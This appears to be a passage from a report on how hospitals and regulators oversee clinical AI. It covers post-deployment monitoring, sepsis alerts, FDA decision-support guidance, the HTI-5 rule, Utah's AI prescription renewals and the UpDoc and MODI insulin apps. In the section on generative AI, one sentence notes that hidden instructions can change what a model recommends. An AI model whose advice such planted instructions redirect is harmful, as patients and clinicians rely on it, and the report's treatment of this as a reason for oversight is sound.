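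To tell these wards apart, reviewers have to examine some of the recommendations that staff accepted. In a random sample of 100, they should find about two wrong ones at launch and about 12 on the ward that stopped checking. If the hospital investigates whenever reviewers find seven or more wrong recommendations, it will catch the problem about 95% of the time and raise a false alarm less than 1% of the time. This assumes reviewers can tell whether the advice was right, which usually means waiting until the patient's outcome is clear.

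Override rates and review times give quicker hints of a problem. If doctors override 5% of recommendations in general but 25% for dialysis patients, the model may have a defect that affects that group. If one ward accepts every recommendation within two seconds, nobody there is reading the output. *Clinical Domain* argues that a clinician who signs an AI-drafted note in under a minute almost certainly hasn't reviewed it. That threshold is too strict for a three-line note, but signing that quickly is a reasonable prompt to look more closely.

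*A global log for medical AI* (2025) proposes a standard record of each use of a model, linked to what happened to the patient afterwards. A hospital can use these records to distinguish a change in its patients from a change in how staff use the model. In a San Diego deployment, researchers used such records to test whether agreement rates and error patterns differed between patient groups.

The invented dialysis case would not have been recorded in override logs, because no alert appeared. The owner of a sepsis model also has to review the earlier scores of patients who developed sepsis.

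Frequent checks produce false alarms. American hospitals that use AI apply it to an average of nine of the 16 purposes that Richwine and colleagues listed. If a hospital has one system for each of nine purposes and checks each system monthly in five patient groups, it runs 45 tests a month. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the hospital can expect about two a month when nothing has changed. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, argue for methods with explicit limits on such errors. They also cite a review that found only 9% of FDA-registered AI health tools had a plan for monitoring after release, so hospitals often have to devise their own.

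If managers use the log to rank clinicians, they will discourage overrides and lose the hospital's best early warning.

### Hospitals that changed course

The University of Michigan paused alerts from Epic's first sepsis model in April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient. Nurses had reported too many alerts. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* suggests that the model may have performed poorly on a new disease. But more than a quarter of hospital patients in the first wave needed intensive care or died, so many of the alerts could have been right. Pausing them made sense in either case if nurses had no time to respond. For a lasting fix, the hospital would need to retrain the model if it was failing, or add staff or raise the alert threshold if the alerts were right but too many to handle.

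Another organisation built its own sepsis model to replace a commercial one that had a false positive rate of 30%, according to *Development and validation of a machine learning model*. During three weeks of use in five hospitals, the new model caught 91% of 98 patients with sepsis and wrongly flagged 6% of 1,798 patients without it. For those 1,798 patients, that means about 108 false alarms instead of the 539 expected at a 30% rate. With only 98 sepsis patients, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 84% to 95%. A lower false positive rate also does not show that a model is better, since a hospital can lower any model's rate by raising the threshold for an alert.

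Cleveland Clinic expanded its use of Bayesian Health's sepsis system in 2025. *Clinical Domain* reports that the system found 46% more sepsis cases than older tools and cut false alerts by 90% across more than 760,000 patient encounters. These figures come from the clinic itself, but if they hold up, local testing has given its doctors a system they have better reason to rely on than the one it replaced.

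A hospital can respond much faster if it decides beforehand what would make it recalibrate, suspend or retire a system. The clinician in charge should be able to switch the system off at any hour without waiting for the committee, but only the committee should be able to switch it back on. Staff should know how to screen patients without it.

### The Joint Commission's guidance

The Joint Commission and CHAI published their guidance on 17 September 2025 (CHAI, 2025). It has seven elements: policies and governance, privacy and transparency, data security, quality monitoring, incident reporting, risk and bias assessment, and training.

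Hospitals should put someone with technical expertise in charge of AI and keep the board informed about its use and outcomes. They should check clinical decision tools more often than administrative ones, and agree with vendors on who will monitor the tools. When appropriate, they should tell patients about AI that directly affects their care. Under the guidance, hospitals should also report safety problems confidentially to an independent organisation, which would let other hospitals learn of a defect before it harms their own patients.

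It leaves out several of the controls that matter most for authority. It has no provisions on alert thresholds, overrides, financial conflicts of interest or naming a person at the hospital who can switch a system off. It was meant as a high-level start, and CHAI has since added more detailed playbooks. Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification* lists the playbooks' eight subjects, which include managing outside suppliers and overseeing a tool throughout its life.

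The guidance is not binding, according to the law firm Fenwick's *Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*. But the US government relies on Joint Commission accreditation when it decides which hospitals can take part in Medicare. If the commission moved these recommendations into its ordinary accreditation rules, most American hospitals would have little choice but to follow them.

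The Joint Commission has so far offered a voluntary certification for hospitals and health systems, launched on 1 June (Joint Commission, 2026). It does not use the certification to approve individual AI products. Hackensack Meridian became the first to earn it, in late July. Surveyors chose which staff to interview, picked tools from an inventory and examined how the group rated those tools' risks. Healthcare Dive reports that the process took three weeks, although the group had been using its own framework for four years, and that applicants pay a fee based on their type and size. A certificate is evidence of good procedures, but too few hospitals are certified to tell yet whether their patients do better.

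### How many hospitals test their models

In the 2024 federal survey, 82% of hospitals with predictive AI had tested at least some of their models for accuracy on their own data, and 74% had tested for bias. Fewer had tested all or most of their models, 71% for accuracy and 57% for bias. Another 15% didn't know whether anyone had tested for accuracy, and 21% didn't know about bias. Hardly any said they had done no testing. The "don't know" answers are worrying because the person responding was usually the one who knew most about the hospital's software.

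Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* gives figures from the 2023 survey of 61% for accuracy testing and 44% for bias testing. These nearly match the federal figures for hospitals that tested all or most of their models that year, so the fair comparison is with 71% and 57% a year later, which is still a clear improvement. The survey did not measure the quality of the tests, so a hospital that checked ten patients could give the same answer as one that checked 10,000.

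Resources make a large difference to testing. Among hospitals that use predictive AI, 76% of those in a larger system tested their models for accuracy and 62% for bias, compared with 41% and 31% of independent hospitals. These figures appear to count only hospitals that tested all or most of their models. But only 37% of independent hospitals use predictive AI, compared with 86% of hospitals in systems. As a result, the share of all hospitals that use predictive models without having tested most of them for accuracy, or without knowing whether they have, is similar in both groups, at about 22% of independent hospitals and 21% of those in systems.

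The gap could widen as the remaining independent hospitals adopt AI. Paige Nong, who led the study of the 2023 data, warns in a University of Minnesota summary that a growing "digital divide" between hospitals threatens fair treatment and patient safety.

### Price's objection

W. Nicholson Price II, a law professor at the University of Michigan, doubts that hospitals everywhere can govern AI locally. He argues in The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* that local governance needs expertise, infrastructure and staff that many smaller or poorer hospitals lack. Those hospitals rely instead on their clinicians, who have neither the time nor the training to evaluate AI.

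If validating and monitoring one system takes 100 staff hours a year, a hospital with nine systems needs 900 hours, about half of a full-time job. Few people in a small town have the skills to do this work. If 18 hospitals use the same nine systems and share the work, each needs to contribute only 50 hours.

Independent hospitals could get some of the same advantage from a shared testing centre. Thirty hospitals with ten sepsis cases each would together have 300, enough to tell a good model from a poor one. But a centre that pools everyone's data can miss a fault at a single hospital. Price describes a pneumonia-detection system that worked where its developers built it but failed elsewhere, because it had learned to recognise features of the original hospital's surroundings. Each hospital would still have to check that its own records feed the model correctly.

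Vendors could do more to govern these systems, since they know the software and can compare results across many customers. But they have a reason to report good news, so hospitals or an outside body would need access to the underlying data.

Price prefers central review. He wants regulators and medical organisations to test whether AI systems work safely with little supervision from clinicians, and experts to check random samples once the systems are in use. Where clinicians stay involved, he wants their role to be clear and limited. He is probably right about hidden defects in a model, because it makes no sense for hundreds of hospitals to search separately for the same dialysis error. But a central body can't know how many nurses are on duty in a particular ward, so it can't know how many false alarms they can handle.

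Even a poor hospital can afford some controls. It can name someone responsible for each system, record changes to its settings, let the senior nurse on duty switch off an alert, and review every sepsis death that occurred without an alert.

### Can the committee check the hospital's own interests?

A hospital committee has good reason to be strict with vendors, because the hospital bears the losses if a product fails. It is a weaker safeguard when the hospital profits from a tool that is bad for patients.

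Medicare often pays American hospitals a fixed amount per stay, so they save money when patients leave early. Suppose software recommends discharge when the risk of a serious relapse is below some limit. If going home is worth G to the patient and a relapse there does harm L, the best limit for the patient is G/L, or 2% when L = 50G. If the hospital also counts a saving equal to G, the limit doubles to 4%. A committee that checks only accuracy would miss this, and members who noticed it would have to ask their own employer to give up the saving.

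The first certified programme combines risk assessment with financial evaluation. *BENZAIT Powers Nation's 1st Healthcare AI Certification*, in Biz New Orleans, reports that the consultancy BENZAIT helps its newly certified client assess risks and also tracks the financial returns on the client's AI tools. Each proposed tool needs an executive sponsor, a "value case" and a risk assessment across 12 areas. BENZAIT's founder, Ralph Whalen, says that "the business case matters as much as the risk case". A hospital can't ignore costs, but whoever rates the risks shouldn't also have to show that the purchase paid off.

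Survey evidence is mixed on whether financial interests discourage hospitals from testing their models. Fierce Healthcare reports that hospitals using models to predict inpatients' risks were more likely to test them locally than those using models for billing. The researchers suggest that hospitals may wrongly think of administrative tools as low-risk, but a financial interest in not examining billing tools closely would produce the same pattern. However, 83% of for-profit hospitals tested for bias, compared with 55% of non-profit ones, the opposite of what we would expect if the profit motive alone explained the lack of testing. Many for-profit hospitals belong to chains, so decisions at a few head offices may account for much of the 83%.

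Research ethics committees are a partial model for an AI committee. American hospitals run these committees themselves, but federal rules require at least one member with no other tie to the institution and bar members from reviewing projects where they have a conflict of interest. An AI committee could adopt both rules. It could also report to the board's quality committee instead of the finance director, and hire outside reviewers for any tool that raises the hospital's income. Managers who want to keep using a system the committee has voted to suspend should have to give the board written reasons.

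## What do regulators require when software advises, and when it acts alone?

Some clinical software reaches hospitals without being examined by any regulator. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, whether software needs FDA review first depends partly on whether a clinician can check its advice.

The FDA's non-binding guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), explains the four conditions that exempt decision support software from regulation as a medical device. The software must not analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart tracing. It must work from ordinary medical information, such as a diagnosis, a single blood result or a published guideline. Its recommendations must go to a health professional, so software that advises patients is a device. Finally, the professional must be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they do not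 rely primarily on the software.

To meet the last condition, the FDA recommends that developers describe the software's purpose, inputs and general method in plain language, along with the patients in its data and the results of its validation studies. The software should also alert the clinician when patient information is missing. Machine learning is allowed, but the FDA gives an example of a tool that fails the condition. The tool was trained on 100,000 cases and suggests follow-up after a mammogram. It fails because its developer doesn't properly disclose the inputs, how the test data differed from the training data, or which variables most influenced a recommendation.

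These disclosures would help a doctor decide whether a model suits their patients. They would do much less to help the doctor judge a single recommendation from an opaque system, because a list of influential variables can't show whether the system weighed them correctly.

The FDA accepts that clinicians can't review advice properly in an emergency, and it cites automation bias as a reason. It therefore treats sepsis alarms as devices, however well the developer explains them. *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), a commentary from the law firm Cooley, objects that the agency's only evidence for automation bias is a 2004 aeronautics paper. There is better evidence now, but it suggests the FDA is too optimistic about non-urgent decisions. The doctors in the Pakistani trial had an average of 12.5 minutes per case, and wrong advice still misled them.

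### What the FDA changed in January 2026

Under the FDA's 2022 guidance, software was a device if it gave a single specific recommendation or a risk score for a particular disease. Critics, including the current chairman of the Senate health committee, argued that the agency had added conditions with no basis in the statute, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). The FDA replaced the guidance on 6 January 2026 without first asking for public comment. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) calls this unusual for changes of this size. The FDA issued a minor correction on 29 January.

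The FDA now says it will not enforce the device rules when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Cooley describes such software as exempt. Gonzalez and Newberger more accurately say that it is still a device, but one the FDA has chosen not to regulate and could decide to regulate without a new law.

| The FDA does not intend to regulate | The FDA regulates as a device |
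|---|---|
| A patient's risk of future cardiovascular events, from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | The same risk over the next 24 hours |
| A suggested antibiotic, from symptoms and recent hospital stays | The same suggestion, if the software also analyses spectroscopy data |
| A care pathway for chronic low back pain | A care pathway for back pain after an injury |
| A draft summary of a radiologist's findings, with a suggested diagnosis | The same summary, if the software reads the scan itself |

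Gonzalez and Newberger point out that nobody knows how far ahead a prediction has to look before the FDA will leave it alone.

### Why developers prefer to sell "support"

All four conditions concern what the software is *intended* to do. The FDA can consider evidence beyond the label, such as a company's advertising, but it does not measure how clinicians use the product. If doctors accept 95% of a risk model's recommendations without checking them, the model has the same legal status as one whose recommendations they always check. In effect, the exemption depends on the doctor's formal authority to decide, even when the software's recommendations determine most decisions in practice.

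A developer can therefore gain a lot from how it describes its product. If FDA clearance would cost $1 million and delay the product by a year in which it would have earned $3 million, the developer is $4 million better off if it can avoid clearance by describing the output as a suggestion "for the clinician to consider". Some of the changes it makes to qualify will help doctors, such as citing the guideline behind a recommendation. But it might also leave out a heart tracing that would have made the model more accurate, because analysing one would make the product a device.

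A reasonable argument for a broad exemption is that much decision support only matches a patient to a published guideline, and requiring clearance for all of it would keep useful tools from doctors. Gonzalez and Newberger, who advise companies on FDA rules, think the agency used to be too strict with some low-risk software. But they ask whether it has now put innovation ahead of safety, since a risk score that has not been properly validated could harm patients.

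### What developers must disclose

Until the end of 2026, a separate federal rule, HTI-1, requires some developers to disclose details of their predictive tools, whether or not the FDA regulates those tools. The rule, finalised in late 2023, covers developers of electronic health records systems certified by the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC). They must disclose 31 "source attributes" for each predictive tool, covering how they built, validated and maintained it. Certification is voluntary, but more than 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians use certified products, according to The National Law Review. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) describes the rule as the first federal transparency requirement for such tools. The California Attorney General (2026) compared the disclosures, often called model cards,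 to a nutrition label.

The requirement had applied for about a year when ONC proposed to drop it. ONC said the cards had not shown clinical usefulness, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*. The proposal drew more than 6,400 comments. TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* reports that the American Hospital Association asked ONC to keep the requirement.

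ONC published the final rule, HTI-5, on 28 October 2026. It scaled back many of its other proposals, removing 14 certification criteria instead of 34, but it still abolished the model cards. Developers will no longer have to disclose any source attributes or follow the risk-management requirements for predictive tools, according to The Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026). Their duty to review the information every year also ends, according to The Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026). The changes take effect on 28 December.

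A hospital committee can use the 31-item card before it buys a tool, even if ONC is probably right that few doctors read it during a shift. One year was too short to find out whether the card led to better purchases. Hospitals will now have to ask for the same information in their contracts, where small hospitals have little bargaining power. They have little reason to expect a lower price, since ONC assumes in its own analysis that developers will spend the savings on new products.

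The National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* points out that developers still have duties under customer contracts, anti-discrimination law and any applicable FDA rules. For exempt software, however, the main federal pressure to disclose will be the FDA's condition that clinicians can review the basis for a recommendation, and no regulator checks before the sale whether the developer has met that condition.

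California has added a duty to look for bias. The 2025 text of SB 503, which the governor signed in September 2026, required developers and deployers to make reasonable efforts to identify clinical AI with a foreseeable risk of biased effects, and to reduce that risk. Deployers also had to keep monitoring the systems they used. A duty to search can reveal problems that a duty to disclose would miss, because a company can't disclose a bias it doesn't know about. The developer of the cost-prediction program, for instance, learned of the program's bias only after outside researchers pointed it out.

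### An exam for generative AI

Regulators usually test medical software on a representative sample of inputs and outputs. A language model can receive almost any question and give almost any answer, so the FDA doubts that this method will work for generative AI. In an August 2026 discussion paper, the agency proposes a "competency-based" approach, modelled loosely on how doctors qualify. Developers would test a product on benchmarks and then confirm its performance in clinical use. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that the FDA would evaluate the finished product as patients or clinicians would use it, not just the foundation model underneath.

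That is a sensible choice because hidden instructions can change what a model recommends. Digital Health Insights' *FDA floats “board exam” model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026) reports that the agency also suggests comparing products with average clinicians and monitoring them for changes after launch.

Medical exams work for people partly because a person who knows one thing usually knows related things. A doctor who can manage a complicated pneumonia almost certainly knows to ask about allergies, but an examiner can't assume this of a language model. A model can also answer correctly once and wrongly the next time, as the tests of kidney dosing showed, so an examiner would have to ask each question many times.

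The consultation closed on 19 October. The AMA called for risk-based oversight that protects patients and supports responsible innovation. AdvaMed, the device makers' trade group, also wants risk-based rules, but it wants to keep the current evaluation methods and limit monitoring. If the FDA can't test a representative sample of a product's answers before sale, more of the product's mistakes will come to light only in use, so monitoring becomes more important, which weakens AdvaMed's case for limiting it.

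### Utah's prescription renewals

In January 2026, Utah announced that an AI system could renew prescriptions without a doctor. Constantin (2026), in *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board*, describes Utah as the first American state to allow this. The system comes from Doctronic, a start-up that charges patients $4 per renewal. The system reviews a patient's prescription history, asks clinical questions, and either sends the renewal to a pharmacy or passes the case to a physician.

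The state and the company set the limits in a contract. The system can renew about 190 common drugs for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed clinician has already prescribed them. It cannot start a new drug, change a treatment plan, or renew controlled substances, painkillers, ADHD drugs or injections. *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that physicians review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the system handles that class alone.

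People with chronic conditions could benefit. A patient who can't get an appointment may run out of blood pressure tablets, and many routine renewals take little more than a glance at the record.

TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports results from the first five months, when physicians still reviewed every recommendation. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and did not recommend it in the other 28%. The table shows the state's percentages as numbers of patients.

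| Per 1,000 requests | Physician agreed | Physician disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal (720) | 655 | 65 wanted more information, such as a lab result |
| AI passed the case on (280) | 193 | 87 thought it too cautious |

If the system had worked alone, those 65 patients would have received a renewal that a physician wasn't yet ready to approve, though they would not necessarily have been harmed. Two physicians would also disagree about some renewals, and the state has not published a comparison with ordinary practice. But the true number could be higher than 65, because the reviewers could see the AI's recommendation and judged each case from the information it had gathered. They might not have known if the AI had failed to ask about a new symptom.

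A review of 250 renewals is also too small to rule out rare but dangerous mistakes. If the system misses a serious drug interaction once in 500 renewals, there is a 61% chance (0.998²⁵⁰) that the first 250 contain no such mistake. Over 100,000 renewals, it would miss about 200. Even a perfect result in 250 renewals is compatible with an error rate of up to 1.2%. Physicians should therefore keep reviewing a random sample after the system starts working alone.

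Doctronic has malpractice insurance that holds its system to the same standard as a physician, which could give injured patients a source of compensation. But Michelle Mello, writing in *JAMA Health Forum*, found the contract unclear about the company's accountability for injuries. She also warned of "scope creep", in which a vendor makes large changes to an accepted tool without facing the same scrutiny again.

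Utah's Medical Licensing Board learned of the agreement only after it took effect. In April the board asked the state to suspend the pilot, arguing that renewing a prescription requires a fresh clinical assessment, for example to check for side effects. The state's AI office replied that physicians were still reviewing every case. Henry's *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts* quotes a later op-ed by John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, who wrote that doctors need to know such systems have been "rigorously evaluated" before they reach patients.

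No federal agency has done that evaluation. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that state and federal laws technically don't allow AI to handle prescriptions, but that Utah waived them and the FDA has signalled that it won't intervene. The FDA had earlier told Politico that the matter fell outside its authority. That position is hard to reconcile with the FDA's own guidance, which treats software that makes recommendations to patients as a device. The Doctronic system does more than recommend, yet has had less federal scrutiny than a risk calculator that uses a heart tracing.

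### Who sets the insulin dose?

UpDoc, a company founded by Stanford doctors, makes an app that talks to adults with type 2 diabetes and tells them how much insulin to take. The FDA cleared it in December 2025, and UpDoc (2026) announced it the following June as the first cleared medical software to use language models that talk to patients.

According to the FDA's decision summary, the patient's clinician chooses the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the blood sugar targets and the rules for adjusting the dose. The clinician also sets the safety protocols for blood sugar that is too high or too low but not yet an emergency. Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* explains that a fixed algorithm calculates the dose, while the language model only handles the conversation. Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* finds the same division in the company's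 patent. The model could still get a spoken blood sugar reading wrong or explain a dose badly, but it can't calculate the dose itself.

This arrangement gives the clinician a manageable task. Checking each patient's dose for two minutes a day would take a clinician with 200 patients nearly seven hours daily. Setting sensible limits for each patient takes far less time, and it is fair to hold the clinician responsible for those limits, but much less fair to blame them for an error in the algorithm's arithmetic.

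UpDoc's founders tested an earlier voice assistant in a randomised trial at Stanford, published in 2023. After eight weeks, 13 of the 16 patients who used it had their blood sugar under control, compared with four of the 16 who received usual care. The difference is large for such a small trial, but the FDA later cleared a different product. Cleveland Clinic and other health systems have begun using the cleared version, but UpDoc's announcement includes no results from them.

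Digital Health Insights' *With UpDoc clearance, FDA sets path for care augmented by AI* (2026) treated the product's narrow scope and preset limits as a sign of the FDA's direction. In September, however, the agency cleared MODI, an app that needs less from the clinician. Made by the Israeli company DreaMed Diabetes, it reads a continuous glucose monitor and recommends insulin doses directly to adults with type 2 diabetes. Clinicians don't have to enter the initial insulin settings or approve each change, according to DreaMed Diabetes' *DreaMed Receives FDA Clearance for MODI* (2026). The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli startup develops injection-based diabetes app, receives FDA clearance* describes it as a prescription product, so a clinician still decides who gets it. After that, the developer's algorithm controls most of what UpDoc leaves to the doctor.

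States decide whether software may practise medicine, even when the FDA has cleared it. The law firm McGuireWoods warns that companies using clinical AI still have to comply with state rules on who can provide care. California's AB 1979, for instance, will bar hospitals and clinics from letting AI do licensed clinical work on its own.

### What prescribers would accept

*The Clinician's Veto*, a survey of 136 American prescribers by LaRocco and colleagues, found little support for AI that prescribes without a clinician's approval. 23.5% supported it for renewing low-risk drugs, the kind of task Utah has chosen, when patients were otherwise uncomplicated. Support fell to 14% when patients were medically complex, and to 5% or less for new prescriptions and high-risk renewals.

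Two-thirds of respondents (67.4%) would not permit AI to prescribe unless it passed a case to a clinician whenever its confidence fell below a set level. This rule works only if the system's confidence is calibrated, so that it is right 95% of the time when it reports 95% confidence. Acting alone on 1,000 cases at that level, a calibrated system makes about 50 mistakes. A system that is right only 85% of the time makes about 150, and no clinician sees them. On a five-point scale, respondents rated the safety of a system with a badly calibrated rule at 2.06 relative to a system with no such rule, which suggests they thought the badly calibrated rule was less safe than having none.

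Only 5.3% thought AI companies should be mainly responsible for setting the confidence level. About 60% preferred a regulator, an independent clinical board or a similar body.

The survey also described four cases in which an AI system issued a new prescription and the patient had a serious reaction. In two, the system acted without reporting its confidence. In the other two, it reported its confidence and referred the case to a clinician, who agreed with the prescription and recorded why. Respondents rated each party's responsibility from 0 to 5. On average, they held organisations more responsible than individuals in all four cases, but the gap was smallest when the system had reported low confidence and the clinician had still agreed with the prescription.

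LaRocco and colleagues conclude that clinicians would accept liability only when they could see enough of the system's reasoning to make a decision under acknowledged uncertainty. The survey can't show this, because in both cases where the system reported its confidence, the clinician had also approved the prescription. Approving a prescription is a good reason to accept responsibility for it, whatever the software reveals. A case in which the clinician approved the prescription without seeing the system's confidence would have separated the two explanations. Most respondents also came from a single university hospital system, and people who dislike such systems may have been more likely to reply.

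There is very little evidence from real patients to test these opinions against. LaRocco and colleagues found only one published prospective trial of autonomous prescribing. In that trial, an algorithm prescribed a drug to prevent a complication of transplants, and physicians could veto the prescription.

The paper warns of commercial bias if FDA clearance becomes the route to prescribing authority, because developers with ties to drug companies would in effect become prescribers on a huge scale. Its main example, Google DeepMind's use of patient records from a London hospital, is about privacy rather than commercial bias. Practice Fusion's opioid alert is much better evidence for the warning, and doctors there still had to write each prescription.

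The risk of commercial influence depends on what a system can choose. Doctronic's system can only renew drugs that a clinician chose, so a drug company has little to gain by influencing it. Doctronic earns $4 per renewal, which gives it a reason to renew too readily, but it also runs a telehealth service that could profit from cases passed to physicians. UpDoc's investors include Eli Lilly, a major insulin manufacturer. Nothing suggests that this has affected the product, and the clinician chooses the insulin. A system that could start new drugs would lack the protection of a clinician's choice, and its regulator would need to know who had paid the developer.

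### Authority that a system can lose

On 13 October 2026, the AMA published a framework for AI agents that carry out clinical functions. Its central principle, as Kallur summarises it, is that clinical authority "should be earned through evidence and maintained through demonstrated performance". Under the framework, clinicians should first establish what the system does and for which patients, then how well it performs and what happens if it fails. They should use these findings to decide what the system may do, who oversees it and who is accountable. They should regularly review both the evidence and the system's authority.

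Utah's pilot follows the first half of the principle, since the system qualifies to work alone one class of drugs at a time. The second half requires a way to withdraw that permission, such as a rule that full physician review resumes if more than a set share of sampled renewals are found unsafe. The framework is not binding. The principles Kallur summarises also don't specify how much evidence is enough, so a vendor could claim to follow them after 250 cases or 25,000.

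The Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB) addresses the problem through the doctor's licence. Its 2024 guidance advises physicians to be ready to give a reason for following an AI recommendation and to record why if they depart from it. Following the advice without a reason may fall below the standard of care even if the patient does well. This is a useful safeguard against doctors accepting recommendations uncritically. When the system is opaque, though, the most honest reason is often that it has performed well on similar patients, and boards should accept that reason when the evidence is good.

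The guidance is of little use when no physician takes part in the decision. State boards can discipline the people they license, but Doctronic's software has no licence, so Utah's board could only write a letter.

### A licence, a clearance or a named physician

| Model | What it provides | What it leaves uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| License the system | A test of competence, limits on its work, and a body that can suspend it | Who compensates patients, and updates made after the test |
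| Approve it as a device | Evidence for a stated use, fault reports and recalls | Exempt software, and how each clinic sets up and staffs the system |
| Keep a named physician responsible | Someone who knows the patient and has to answer for their care | Hidden defects, and decisions too numerous to review |

Eric Bressman, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, has argued in *Health Affairs* for licensing clinical AI. A similar proposal in Congress, H.R. 238, would let an authorised AI system count as a practitioner who can prescribe drugs. Licensing suits a system with many tasks better than device clearance does, because a licence can begin with supervised practice and expand as the evidence improves.

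Medical licensing is designed for individuals who each treat a limited number of patients and change slowly. If 1,000 doctors each renew 2,000 prescriptions a year and get one in 200 wrong, they make 10,000 mistakes in total. One AI system handling all 2 million renewals with the same error rate would make just as many, probably concentrated among similar patients. A board can suspend one of those doctors without much disruption, but it might hesitate to suspend the system because somebody else would have to do all 2 million renewals. The system could also change overnight with an update.

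Device approval handles updates better, because a manufacturer generally needs a new clearance for a change that could significantly affect safety, unless the FDA has approved the plan for that change in advance. The FDA can also require reports of injuries from every state. But it doesn't regulate the practice of medicine, so it can't require a clinic to have enough staff for the cases a system passes on. Most devices reach the market because they resemble an earlier product, and few have evidence on patient outcomes.

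A named physician gives the patient someone to call, and can notice when a prescription renewal no longer makes sense because the patient is pregnant or has stopped eating. But if the physician answers for every decision the system makes, they become a "liability sink", a person held liable for errors they had little control over.

UpDoc combines FDA clearance with a named physician, which looks like the best arrangement for now. The FDA examines the algorithm, which the physician can't do, and the physician sets limits for the individual patient. Utah's arrangement is closer to a licence granted by contract and backed by an insurer. That arrangement would be stronger if the FDA tested the software and the medical board could suspend it.

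The case for federal review is also simpler when software acts alone. Congress exempted decision support because it assumed a clinician would review the basis for the advice. No clinician does that review when a system sends a prescription straight to the pharmacy.
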